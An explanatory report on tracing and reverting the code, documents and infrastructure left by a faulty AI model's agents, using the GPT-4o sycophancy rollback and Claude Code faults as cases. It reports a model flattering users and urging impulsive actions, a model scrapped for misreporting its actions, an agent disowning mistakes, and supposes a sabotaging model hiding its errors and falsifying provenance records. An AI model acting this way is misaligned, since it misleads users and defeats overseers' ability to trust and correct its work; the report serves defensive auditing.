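# Undoing the work of a faulty AI model: the code, documents and infrastructure its agents leave behind

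## What rolling back a model leaves in place

In a model rollback, developers withdraw a new version of an AI model that has turned out to behave badly and return an earlier version to service. The code, settings and documents that the withdrawn version wrote stay where they are. An agent is a model that can act, for instance by editing files or running programs, as well as answer questions. An artifact is anything an agent leaves behind that persists after its session. To undo a faulty model's work, an organization has to find the artifacts, decide which to keep, and repair or remove the rest. Whether it can do so depends heavily on provenance records, which show which person or agent produced an artifact, when, and in which session.

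OpenAI carried out an ordinary rollback in April 2025. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier model first, and paying users were due to get it later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

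OpenAI revised the system prompt on Sunday night and began replacing the model with the earlier version on Monday. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, posted a comparison of the system prompts before and after the first fix. He quoted an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later attributed the problem mainly to training, particularly a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both may well have contributed. From Sunday night until the rollback reached them, users were talking to the sycophantic model under a corrected prompt, and it presumably behaved differently than it had on Saturday. The label "GPT-4o" is therefore not enough to identify which combination of model and prompt produced a given answer.

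The bad answers remained in people's chat histories after the rollback, and the effects of anything people had done because of them remained too. OpenAI published two statements on the affair, the one above and the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and neither describes any attempt to find the bad answers or warn the people who had received them. ChatGPT can also store notes about a user for later conversations. OpenAI reported that this memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A note saved over that weekend would still have been available to the restored model on Tuesday, unless somebody had deleted it.

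With a chatbot, most of what remains is in people's heads. A coding agent leaves its remains in working systems.

### One agent's working day

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and passes the contents back. An agent's configuration consists of the model version, the harness version, the system prompt and the settings. As the GPT-4o case suggests, the fault can lie in any of these or in the way they combine. In some products, several models may also contribute to a single afternoon's work. In October 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, launched Copilot Fusion. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, described it as a system that decides which AI model, or mix of models, handles each step of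 a coding task.

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent with one fault in its current configuration. When a request to another system gets no reply, the agent tries again without checking whether the first attempt went through. This is harmless for most requests, but with a payment it can mean charging the customer twice.

An engineer at an online shop asks an AI agent to stop the checkout from failing when the card processor is slow. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores the current files and the history of changes to them. The agent writes a function that retries failed payments and saves its edits as a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author, a time and a message. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the commit to the main copy of the code that everyone shares. The proposal is then reviewed, possibly by another model. At Anthropic, which develops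 the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are added, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Once the proposal is approved, the changes are merged, or made part of the main copy. The new code reaches customers only after a deployment, when the shop installs the new version on its servers and starts it there.

A deployment configuration is a file of settings that control how the program runs on those servers, such as how many servers to use and how many seconds to wait for a reply. The agent edits this file too, raising the number of retries allowed from one to five.

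After lunch it documents its work. It writes a company wiki page to tell support staff that they can safely resubmit a failed payment. It also edits the repository's context file, which holds standing instructions that agents read at the start of a session and usually has a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. There it adds a line instructing future agents to use the retry function for every call to an outside service.

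The engineer then mentions a backlog of failed orders from the previous week. The agent writes a script, a short program for a single job, to resubmit them. It saves the script on a shared server, outside the repository, and schedules it to run every night. To keep track of the orders, it creates a small database with the cloud provider from which the shop rents computing power and storage by the hour.

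The session ends at six. The next morning the company hears that the model is faulty and switches the agent to the previous version. If the company rents its model from a developer that still offers the older version, the switch may take only one changed line and a few minutes. But the faulty version's work stays in place. The retry function keeps charging cards, the script runs again that night, and a support worker follows the wiki page while helping a customer. When the restored model starts its first session, it reads the context file, which still contains an instruction from the faulty version.

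### Two properties that decide how hard an artifact is to undo

For each artifact, the type of file matters less than whether an earlier version survives and whether other people, programs or agents act on it.

| Artifact | Does an earlier version survive? | Who or what acts on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code (the retry function) | Yes, in the repository's history | The checkout program, and any later code that calls the function |
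| Deployment configuration | Yes, if the company keeps the file in a repository; otherwise often not | The servers, from the next deployment onward |
| Wiki page | Usually, in the page history | Support staff, and agents that search the wiki |
| Context file | Yes, in the repository's history | Every agent that starts a session in the repository |
| Script on a shared server | Only if someone has backed it up | The scheduler, every night |
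| Cloud database | No, unless the company has turned on backups | The script, and any program that reads the orders |

Whether a system has a history of changes depends on what the organization set up beforehand. Repositories and most wikis keep one by design. Shared servers and cloud services often keep one only for customers who have asked, and sometimes paid, for it. A history started after a fault is discovered won't include the changes the agents have already made.

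Four of the six artifacts (the function, the page, the script and the database) did not exist the day before, so deleting them restores the earlier state. This is a full remedy only if nobody else has come to rely on them. By Wednesday the database may hold orders that exist nowhere else, and deleting it would destroy the shop's records along with the agent's mistake.

How hard an agent's work is to undo can change by the hour, depending on whether anyone has used it. If nobody has opened a faulty wiki page, restoring the earlier version or deleting the page fixes the problem. But if a support worker has already followed the page and charged a customer twice, correcting the page doesn't reverse the charge. Merged code falls between the easy and hard cases. Restoring the old text takes minutes, but the effects of the merged code remain, as does any newer code built on it. Merged code can also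 stay in use long after the model version that wrote it is gone.

Context files deserve particular suspicion because the agents that read them produce further artifacts. They also tend to be in busy repositories. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub found that repositories created in the year to September 2026 averaged eight times as many commits if they contained an agent configuration file. The files may not cause the activity, since busy projects may simply be more likely to write one. Either way, one bad line in such a file can do damage in many sessions, and the resulting commits will carry the name of whichever agent made them, including the restored one.

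A search for the faulty version's own work would therefore miss some of the damage even if the records were perfect. Records are seldom perfect. The commit from that morning has an author and a time but may not name the model version, and the script may have no record of where it came from.

### Restoring an earlier version as a form of control

The ability to restore an earlier version of a model is more valuable than it may seem, because human organizations have no equivalent. A company that finds one of its departments has gone wrong can dismiss the manager, retrain the staff or rewrite the rules, but it cannot return the department to an earlier state. Some of the people have left, and those who stayed remember what they learned and keep some of their habits. Similarly, a legislature that repeals a law restores the earlier text but does not change the officials who applied the law.

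A model version is a very large set of stored numbers, so a developer that still has the file and the machines to run it can restore the earlier version exactly, everywhere it was in use. The restored version carries over nothing from the period when its replacement was running. OpenAI did this in about a day for a product that 500 million people were using each week. It is hard to think of a large human institution whose management could reverse a change in everyone's conduct so completely.

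Rolling back a model has limits even apart from the artifacts it leaves in place. Someone has to notice the fault first. Before OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and the company released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The earlier version also has to be good enough to go back to. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the rollback returned users to a model with a milder form of a known problem.

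The artifacts a faulty model leaves behind limit how much control a rollback gives. They keep having effects without any model involved, as the nightly script does. More troublesome, they can also influence the restored model, because a model's behavior depends on what it reads as well as on its weights. A coding agent reads the context file, the surrounding code and perhaps the wiki. If all of these now use or recommend blind retries, an earlier version that never had the habit may well pick it up from them.

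An agent's work can be easier to trace, though, than a dismissed manager's advice. A company could, in principle, list every commit an agent made, with the exact text before and after, and reverse the ones it chose, but it could not list every piece of advice a manager gave over four months. An organization that keeps good version history and provenance records may be able to roll back most of what the model wrote as well as the model itself. Without those records, rolling back the model gives the organization control over only the agent's future work.

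### How much of the work agents now do

The size of the problem depends on how much agents write, which rose steeply during 2026. More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, EconoTimes reported from the platform's annual figures. GitHub counted 110 million such requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. Pull requests are proposals, and people may have rewritten or rejected many of them, so the 40% figure does not measure the share of finished code that agents wrote.

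The share is higher at the companies that build the models. Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By late October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, put the figure for Claude's own code at 90%. Google's figure was 75% of new code in April. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out that nobody has measured the share for the software industry as a whole. Figures from AI developers are a poor guide to the share at a bank or a hospital.

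A faulty configuration can now do a great deal of work even in a short exposure window, the period during which it is in use in an organization. The GPT-4o update was in service for about five days. At September's rate, agents from all developers draft some 18 million pull requests on GitHub in that time, though the share from any one configuration is unknown. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nothing suggests that those fixes were faulty, but if they had been, an engineer rechecking them at half an hour each would have needed about ten working weeks.

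## Establishing what was faulty, and during which period

To search for a faulty agent's work, an organization needs to know which configuration was at fault, what it did wrong, and between which dates (the exposure window). Developers rarely know all of this when the first complaints arrive, and their customers, who hold most of the artifacts, usually know less.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an unusually well-documented case. Through March and April 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes in a post-mortem published on April 23, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. All three were in the harness or its settings. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) pointed out that none of them touched the model's weights (its stored numbers).

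### Three faults under unchanged model names

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program looked frozen. Anthropic added notices telling users they could switch back, but most stayed at medium. According to the post-mortem, Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

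On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that contained a caching bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. The agent went on editing with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

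When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, it also added a line to the system prompt that limited output to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the line on April 20. A company that blamed Opus 4.7 and went back to Opus 4.6 on April 17 would still have had this fault, because the older model ran under the same prompt.

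The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, the caching bug 15 and the length limit 4. The effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for 12 days, so at least one fault was present for 41 days, 37 from March 4 to April 10 and 4 from April 16 to April 20. Searching everything between the first and last dates would cover 47 days, including six when none of the three faults was present.

Anthropic's release notes give a different window for some customers. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the March 4 version lowered the default effort on Opus 4.6 to medium for Max and Team subscribers. The April 7 version raised it for Team and Enterprise customers, and for people using Claude Code with an API key (a credential for pay-as-you-go access) or through a cloud provider. For Pro and Max, the plans for individuals, the default on the older models went up only with the April 22 version.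 A Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 and never changed the setting would therefore have had a continuous window of 49 days. The notes don't give the date when medium effort began for API-key customers.

### Telling an affected session from an unaffected one

Many sessions inside these dates were unaffected. A company can separate them out if it has kept the right facts about each one.

| Fault | Models | Dates in the post-mortem | What marks an affected session |
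|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 4 to April 7 | Effort level at medium |
| Caching bug | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 26 to April 10 | Client version older than 2.1.101, and an earlier pause of more than an hour |
| Length limit in the prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | April 16 to 20 | Client version from April 16 onward but older than 2.1.116 |

The client version (the version of Claude Code on the engineer's machine) is a better guide than the date to which bugs were present. An engineer who had not updated by April 12 presumably still had the bug that Anthropic fixed on April 10.

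Whether the faults affected a company also depends on the harness it used. Anthropic found that they affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork (a similar agent for office work) and the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. They did not affect programs that sent requests straight to the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for other software. A company can't tell from its bills which of these it was using, because Claude Code can also run on an API key. The April 7 release note shows that Claude Code had the lower default when run this way.

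Suspect work can begin partway through a day. For example, an engineer on a Team plan might have used Opus 4.6 on April 8 in a single session on version 2.1.94, working from 9:00 to 17:00 with a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:15. If there was no other long pause, the morning's commits are clean, because the effort default was back at high, but everything after lunch is suspect. Searching by model name, date or version returns the whole day's work, so only the 75-minute gap between timestamps shows where the suspect work begins.

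Few companies will have had every field they needed for the spring's sessions, because Anthropic added some of them too late. Claude Code can send usage data to a customer's own monitoring system, but that data did not include the effort level until the April 22 version, two days after the last of the three fixes. Anthropic added the customer's plan, seat type and provider on November 3, according to its release notes (2026).

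### Faults that customers could not locate

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's output, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported from the company's post-mortem that September. One bug misrouted requests, and in its worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 between August 25 and September 2. The third bug was in a compiler that translates code for one of the three makes of chip Anthropic runs Claude on, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

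The model names stayed the same throughout, and nothing on the customer's machine had to change. Whether a request went wrong depended on which servers handled it and how, which customers do not normally see. Only the developer could identify the affected requests. Customers had at best a probability for each request, which is hard to turn into a probability for each artifact because an agent makes many requests during a task. If each request had independently run a 16% risk, a task of 20 requests would have included at least one bad one with probability 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. If the same users had instead kept landing on the same wrong servers, far fewer tasks would have been affected, but those much more heavily. The published figure is consistent with either pattern.

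The published dates also changed. *Model output quality* (Willison, 2025), posted on September 9, quotes Anthropic's status page, which dated one fault in Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a growing effect from August 29, and another in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. The second range is ten days for Haiku 3.5, but InfoQ, drawing on the post-mortem, reported "almost two weeks". A customer who had already used the status page to date the faulty period would have had to revisit those dates.

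### What kind of fault it was

How much depends on the dates varies with what went wrong.

The three changes of spring 2026 made the agent's work generally worse, which leaves nothing specific to search for, because a careless edit from a faulty agent looks like anyone else's. The organization has to build its suspect set (all the artifacts it attributes, with certainty or some probability, to the faulty configuration) from configuration and date alone, and most of those artifacts may well be sound. If the 3% drop meant three more failures in every hundred tasks, a company that gave the agent 1,000 tasks between April 16 and 20 would have about 30 extra failures, mixed in with the ones it would have had anyway. It could find and fix failures, but it could not tell which were the extra ones.

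Transcripts, the stored logs of agent sessions, can help reviewers decide which suspect work to check first. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), the GitHub user benvanik published Claude's analysis of 6,852 session files from four software projects. About 6% of the agent's edits in early February were to files it had not recently read, compared with 34% between March 8 and 23. Such edits are a sensible place to start reviewing, though they aren't necessarily bad.

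The online shop's retry function is a different case, because the agent repeats a single error wherever the occasion arises. Claude Code has had errors of this sort. Windows marks the end of each line in a text file with two characters, where most other systems use one. On March 17, 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that had silently converted these line endings when the agent overwrote a file, and on April 1 it fixed another that had doubled them. Such errors leave a recognizable pattern, so a company can search all its files for doubled line endings without knowing who wrote each file or when. The oldest match gives a rough date for when the fault began. Some of the September 2025 faults could be searched for too, since they put odd characters or broken code into the output, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

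Searching for a signature works less well when the error removes something. The April 1 version also fixed a bug that had stripped the pairs of spaces that force a line break in some documents. Because the spaces are gone, finding where they were requires comparing the current files with an older copy.

Deliberate sabotage would be the hardest fault to trace. A sabotaging model could vary its errors to avoid leaving a signature, and do good work most of the time to keep average quality up. It would also be writing much of the evidence, including commit messages, code comments, session summaries and its answers when engineers ask what it changed. Investigators who suspect sabotage can't use any of these to clear work. They have to rely on what the harness and other systems logged independently, such as the commands that ran and the files that changed. They also have to treat the configuration's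 whole time in service as suspect, because a stretch of apparently good behavior doesn't clear the work done during it.

A model's reports can be unreliable without any sabotage. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of them about reporting the actions it took during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Even an honest report may be of little use for dating a fault. The analysis of benvanik's sessions ends with a note in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it could not tell "from the inside" whether it was thinking deeply.

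### Why the start date is usually uncertain

Investigators can normally date the end of a fault, because somebody fixed it, but they usually have to infer, often weeks later, when it began. Even the end date can be disputed. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had found the length instructions still in Claude Code's prompt after their announced removal.

Faults take time to detect. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but could not at first tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. The caching bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. Two unrelated experiments then helped make the bug harder to find, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. In September 2025, too, internal checks missed the faults and Anthropic found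 them through user reports, according to The Decoder.

Developers don't announce every change, either. Anthropic's long release notes of March 26, April 10 and April 16 omit the caching change, its repair and the length limit. A customer trying to match a bad week to the notes would have found only the change in effort. The notes also list a fix on March 11 for a fault on three cloud platforms, where some subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands part of a job, had been silently running on older model versions than requested. The model name in the settings was therefore wrong for part of the work in those sessions.

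A change may also reach users gradually. In benvanik's files, Claude Code hid the text of the model's reasoning in 1.5% of cases on March 5, 25% on March 7, 58% on March 8 and all of them from March 12. If this had been the fault, a window starting on March 5 would have included much unaffected work, and one starting on March 12 would have missed most of a week in which some work was affected. The analysis linked the hidden reasoning to the decline in quality, partly because complaints surfaced on March 8, the day the share passed half. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display and not the reasoning itself, so the matching dates had pointed to the wrong change.

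The same files raise a harder problem. One measure in them is how many files the agent read for each edit it made, and it had fallen well before Anthropic's first dated change:

| Week beginning (2026) | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 |
| February 2 | 6.3 |
| February 9 | 5.2 |
| February 16 | 2.8 |
| February 23 | 3.2 |
| March 2 | 2.5 |
| March 9 | 2.2 |
| March 16 | 1.7 |

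There may have been an earlier change that Anthropic has not described. But Anthropic also introduced Opus 4.6 to Claude Code that February, and the new model may have had different habits. The user's own work was changing too, from a few sessions at a time in February to sometimes ten or more in March. The biggest fall in the table comes between the first two weeks, most of which benvanik counts as good. The baseline is only about two weeks long because the January logs are lost; according to the user, Claude deleted them. This evidence is too thin to move the start of the window to February with any confidence, but it is enough to justify keeping February's records.

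Tools built after the trouble began can also suggest a misleading start date. The user in this case wrote a script to catch the agent stopping early or disowning its mistakes. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. The lack of earlier hits may only mean that nobody was checking yet, because the user had added each phrase the script looked for in response to a particular incident. Running the finished script over the old transcripts would be a fairer test.

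A developer's exposure to a faulty model can begin before the public release, because its staff may use the model first. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A developer with such an evaluation could reasonably start the exposure period on the day the model passes it.

### What a wrong window costs

If a company's agents make 200 commits a day, all with Claude Code at its default settings, the 41-day window contains 8,200 commits. Rechecking them at half an hour each would take 4,100 hours, or about a year's work for two engineers.

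If the company moves the start back to February 16 because of figures like benvanik's, it adds 16 days, 3,200 commits and 1,600 hours to the search. If those weeks were sound, the search's precision (the share of what it finds that really is the faulty configuration's work) falls from 100% to 72%, and the company may revert good changes, including repairs to older bugs. If the company instead counts only the caching bug and the length limit as faults and starts on March 26, the search covers 19 of the 41 days. Its recall (the share of the faulty configuration's work that it finds) is then 46%, and it misses the 4,400 oldest commits, which other people and agents have had the longest time to build on.

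Whether it is worse to review too short a period or too long a one depends on the kind of fault. If the work is only slightly worse than usual, rechecking a doubtful two weeks may take more effort than the errors justify. If the company suspects sabotage, a single missed artifact could be the sabotaged one, so it has to review a long period and accept that a lot of that review will be wasted. If the error is searchable, the company can search everything and has little need to choose a period.

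A company can list artifacts from the earliest plausible date and review them from the most probable one, because listing takes little work compared with reviewing or reverting. Saving the records is more urgent than either, because they expire. The April 10 version of Claude Code fixed a bug that, under one combination of settings, had deleted conversation history after 30 days even when the customer had asked to keep it longer. When the post-mortem appeared on April 23, a 30-day history reached back only to March 24, so the first 20 days of the window were already gone.

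## Using provenance records to list what the model wrote

Once a company knows which configuration was faulty and roughly when, it needs a list of the artifacts that configuration produced. The easiest way to get one is to query records made while the agent was working. Those records need to link each artifact to a configuration. Most existing records show that an agent contributed to a commit, but they often omit the model version and almost always omit the harness version and settings.

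### Accounts, trailers, notes and attestations

Git, which keeps the history of most repositories, records an author for every commit, and an agent can have its own account to list as the author. Searching by account is quick and accurate. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) checked 184 commits they found this way for *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, and all were genuine agent commits. But the account usually belongs to the product and stays the same when the vendor changes the underlying model.

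Many agents commit under the engineer's name instead and add a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message, that credits the agent as co-author. Only some tools include the model's name there. In 2025 Claude Code's trailer gave only the name Claude. By early 2026 it also gave the model, for instance Claude Opus 4.6, while the trailers of GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor gave only the product. Aider, an open-source coding tool, can add the model's name in brackets.

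The model name in a commit trailer still doesn't identify the model's configuration. In spring 2026, an Opus 4.6 commit from a faulty Claude Code session could have exactly the same trailer as one from a sound session. In some tools the model writes the trailer itself, following an instruction in its prompt. A model that has started to ignore instructions may leave the trailer out, and a sabotaging one could falsify it.

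A git note is text attached to an existing commit. Git stores notes separately, so adding one doesn't change the commit's identifier, which Git computes from the commit's contents and history. A harness could therefore attach a full description of the agent's configuration to each commit. But Git's ordinary commands for copying a repository don't copy notes by default, so the notes may exist only on the laptop where the agent ran.

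None of these records shows where the code went next. Customers use programs that a build system has assembled from commits. A build attestation is the build system's signed statement about what it produced. In-toto, an open framework for securing the steps between source code and finished software, defines the general form. The statement identifies a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and attaches facts about it. SLSA, a set of security levels for software builds, specifies those facts, including the build service, the parameters and the source commit. Altering the statement afterwards invalidates the signature.

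At the online shop, an engineer would use Git to find which later commits include the one that added the retry function. Attestations for those commits would then identify the affected builds, and the deployment logs would identify the servers. This is very useful for finding where faulty code is running, but the attestations don't show that an agent wrote the code, because they record how the build system made the program, not who wrote the source.

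### The Agent Trace format

In January 2026 Cursor's developers published a draft format for recording which lines of a file came from which model. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is open to any vendor. Suppose the engineer from the April 8 example, who took a long lunch during a Claude Code session, had been working on the retry function that afternoon. A record of the work might look like this:

```json
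{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7b1f0c52-93de-4c1a-8e27-5d0a6f3c9b14",
  "timestamp": "2026-04-08T14:10:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "8d2f6a0b9c3e57f1a4b60d9e2c7f5831ab04e96d"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "claude-code", "version": "2.1.94" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "checkout/retry.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "urn:session:4182",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
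        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-6"
      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 12,
        "end_line": 41,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5e90c2d7"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The contributor is a human, an AI, a mixture, or unknown. For an AI, the record can include a model identifier. The range covers lines 12 to 41 as they stood in the commit listed under "revision". If one agent hands over to another partway through a file, each range can have its own contributor. The conversation link leads to the session that produced the lines.

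To list suspect work, the company would select every record with an affected model and a tool version older than 2.1.101, which fixed the caching bug. This record would match, but whether its lines are suspect depends on whether the session was paused for more than an hour. The engineer has to follow the link to the session to check.

An engineer can also start from a line of the current code. The command `git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line of a file. The engineer finds the trace for that commit and file, then the range that contains the line. If someone has since added ten lines at the top of the file, today's line 30 is line 20 in the trace, but `git blame` can report the old number as well.

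The content hash can be used to find code that has moved. If an engineer moves the 30-line retry function to another file, its hash stays the same, and a program can find it by hashing every block of 30 lines. If even one character has changed, the hash no longer matches. The hashes in Cursor's examples are also short, with about 4.3 billion possible values. Comparing 6,000 of them with every block of the right length in ten million lines of code would produce about 14 accidental matches, which is tolerable if someone checks each match before acting on it.

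*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) shows how useful a working conversation link is. Claude wrote all of a 21,000-line program in 210 commits and 25 sessions, and Leith kept the transcripts. Using those and the Git history, Leith could trace blocks of code to the instruction, discovery or self-correction that led to them. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, the tests caught a real error before any commit. Such errors would show an investigator the kinds of mistakes a faulty configuration tends to make, but the commit history doesn't record them.

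Most of the fields useful for listing a model's work are optional in the Agent Trace specification. The smallest valid record shows only that an AI wrote, for example, lines 1 to 50 of a file, without identifying the model, tool, commit or conversation. The specification has no standard field for the system prompt or effort level, though vendors can add their own. Cursor leaves storage to implementers and expects implementations to differ in how they handle rebases and merges. If an agent writes a script that generates code, that code should count as the agent's, but the implementer has to detect it, for example by comparing the files before and after the script runs.

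The format also has no signature, so anyone who can edit a record can change which model it names without leaving evidence in the record. It covers only files under version control, so the shop's wiki page and cloud database need some other record. The format is also new, and its published schema accepts only two-part version numbers, so it would reject the three-part numbers in the specification's own examples.

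| Record | Model version | Harness version | Prompt and settings | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent account | Rarely | No | No | Whole commit |
| Co-author trailer | In some tools | Rarely | No | Whole commit |
| Git note | If the harness writes it | If the harness writes it | If the harness writes it | Whole commit, or finer if the note lists lines |
| Agent Trace | Optional | Optional | Only in custom fields | Range of lines |
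| Build attestation | No | No | No | Finished file |

### How records go missing

People sometimes leave out provenance records deliberately. For example, Claude Code has a setting that turns off its co-author trailer, and one line in a shared settings file can turn it off for a whole team.

More often, nobody chooses how an agent's commits are attributed. An agent running in an engineer's terminal uses whatever Git credentials it finds there, so its commits look like the engineer's own. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. Their agents wrote a computer-checked proof of a theorem that underlies MIP\*=RE, a major result in quantum complexity theory. The project is a rare test of provenance records because agents are known to have written every commit.

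Of the 2,778 commits, 464 were under agents' accounts and another 324 had agent trailers, for a total of 788, or 28.4%. The other 1,990 look like human work. Lu and colleagues explain that early sessions used the default credentials of the machines they ran on, and that the team set up agent accounts and trailers only later.

The 28.4% is therefore an average over a period with few marks and a period with more. A firm that configures its agents properly from the first day should mark a much larger share of its commits, and one that never does could easily mark a smaller share. The figure also counts commits with any mark, whether or not the mark identifies a model. The project's usage logs list 18 models, and the audit doesn't show how many of the 788 marks identify one of them.

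A search for one model's work between two dates needs both a model name and a date. In those usage logs, only about 2% of the recorded tokens (the units of text that models process) have no model name, but more than a fifth have no date. The review discussions are also misleading about who took part. All 782 replies that developers' accounts posted to comments on particular lines of code came from agents using the developers' credentials.

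Marks can also disappear when an engineer uses a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit. The original authors and trailers may be lost. Khosravani and Mockus compared their count of commits with another team's count of pull requests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests but left only 843 commits with a recognizable signature. The other team had found Codex in 84,704 repositories, and a search of commits found it in only 37 of those. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to squash merging.

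This loss can often be repaired. GitHub normally keeps the original pull request with its separate commits, and usually puts the request's number in the message of the squashed commit. A company that has kept its pull requests can therefore trace the squashed commit back to the original ones. It should do this before moving the repository to another host, since the move may copy the Git history without the pull requests.

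A rebase recreates a series of commits on top of newer code. The commits keep their messages and trailers but get new identifiers, so an Agent Trace record that contains an old identifier refers to a commit that is no longer in the main history. Git notes also stay with the old commits unless someone has configured Git to copy them. Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, has change identifiers that stay the same after a rebase, and Cursor's Agent Trace format allows for them.

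Copying code between repositories loses more provenance, because the text arrives without its history. `git blame` in the new repository then shows whoever pasted it. Content hashes can find an exact copy if somebody keeps the hashes from both repositories in one place.

Later edits can hide which lines the agent wrote. If an engineer renames a variable throughout a retry function, `git blame` assigns every changed line to the engineer, although the faulty logic is still the agent's. An automatic formatter can reassign lines across a whole repository in one commit. The trailer that identifies the agent's original commit is still in the history, so a search for faulty work should cover the history as well as the current lines.

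### How much one kind of search misses

In a census of more than 180 million repositories, Khosravani and Mockus looked for agents' accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags in authors' names, and configuration files. In data up to the autumn of 2025, they found 850,157 Claude Code commits using accounts and message signatures together. Accounts alone identified 28,154 of these, or 3.3%. In the next dataset, which ran to April 2026, the share was 4.0%.

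The gap exists mostly because Claude Code normally commits under the engineer's name. A company searching for Claude Code's commits should start with commit-message trailers. By the census's figures, message signatures alone would have found over 99% of the 850,157 commits.

But that total includes only commits with at least one of the two marks, and nobody knows how many had neither. The search for message signatures found 21,971 of the 28,154 commits identified separately by Claude's account, or 78%, which gives a hint of how many it misses. The rate may well be different for commits under an engineer's name, because a co-author line is more useful there than on a commit that already has Claude as its author.

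Searches also return some commits that don't belong in the list. In hand-checked samples, 75% of message-signature matches were genuine in the earlier data and 90.5% in the later data. For matches on tags in authors' names, the figures were 79% and 87%. One of the false author-name matches arose because some programmers are named Claude. Of 146 genuine message-signature matches, seven were commits that a person had written, with an agent only as co-author.

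Configuration files help identify agents that leave no mark on commits, but they provide very little evidence about any particular commit. The census found 21,078 projects with Claude's configuration files in the later data, and 63.6% of them also had a commit with Claude's mark. In the rest, somebody had set up Claude and may have used it every day or never. These repositories are a good place for a company to look for unrecorded agent work.

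### Tracing a bug back to its commit

Investigators can also start from a known bug, trace it to the commit that caused it, and from there find the agent. The usual method is the SZZ algorithm, named after the initials of the three researchers who published it in 2005. It takes the lines that the bug fix deleted or changed and runs `git blame` on the version just before the fix. The commits that last changed those lines are suspected of causing the bug.

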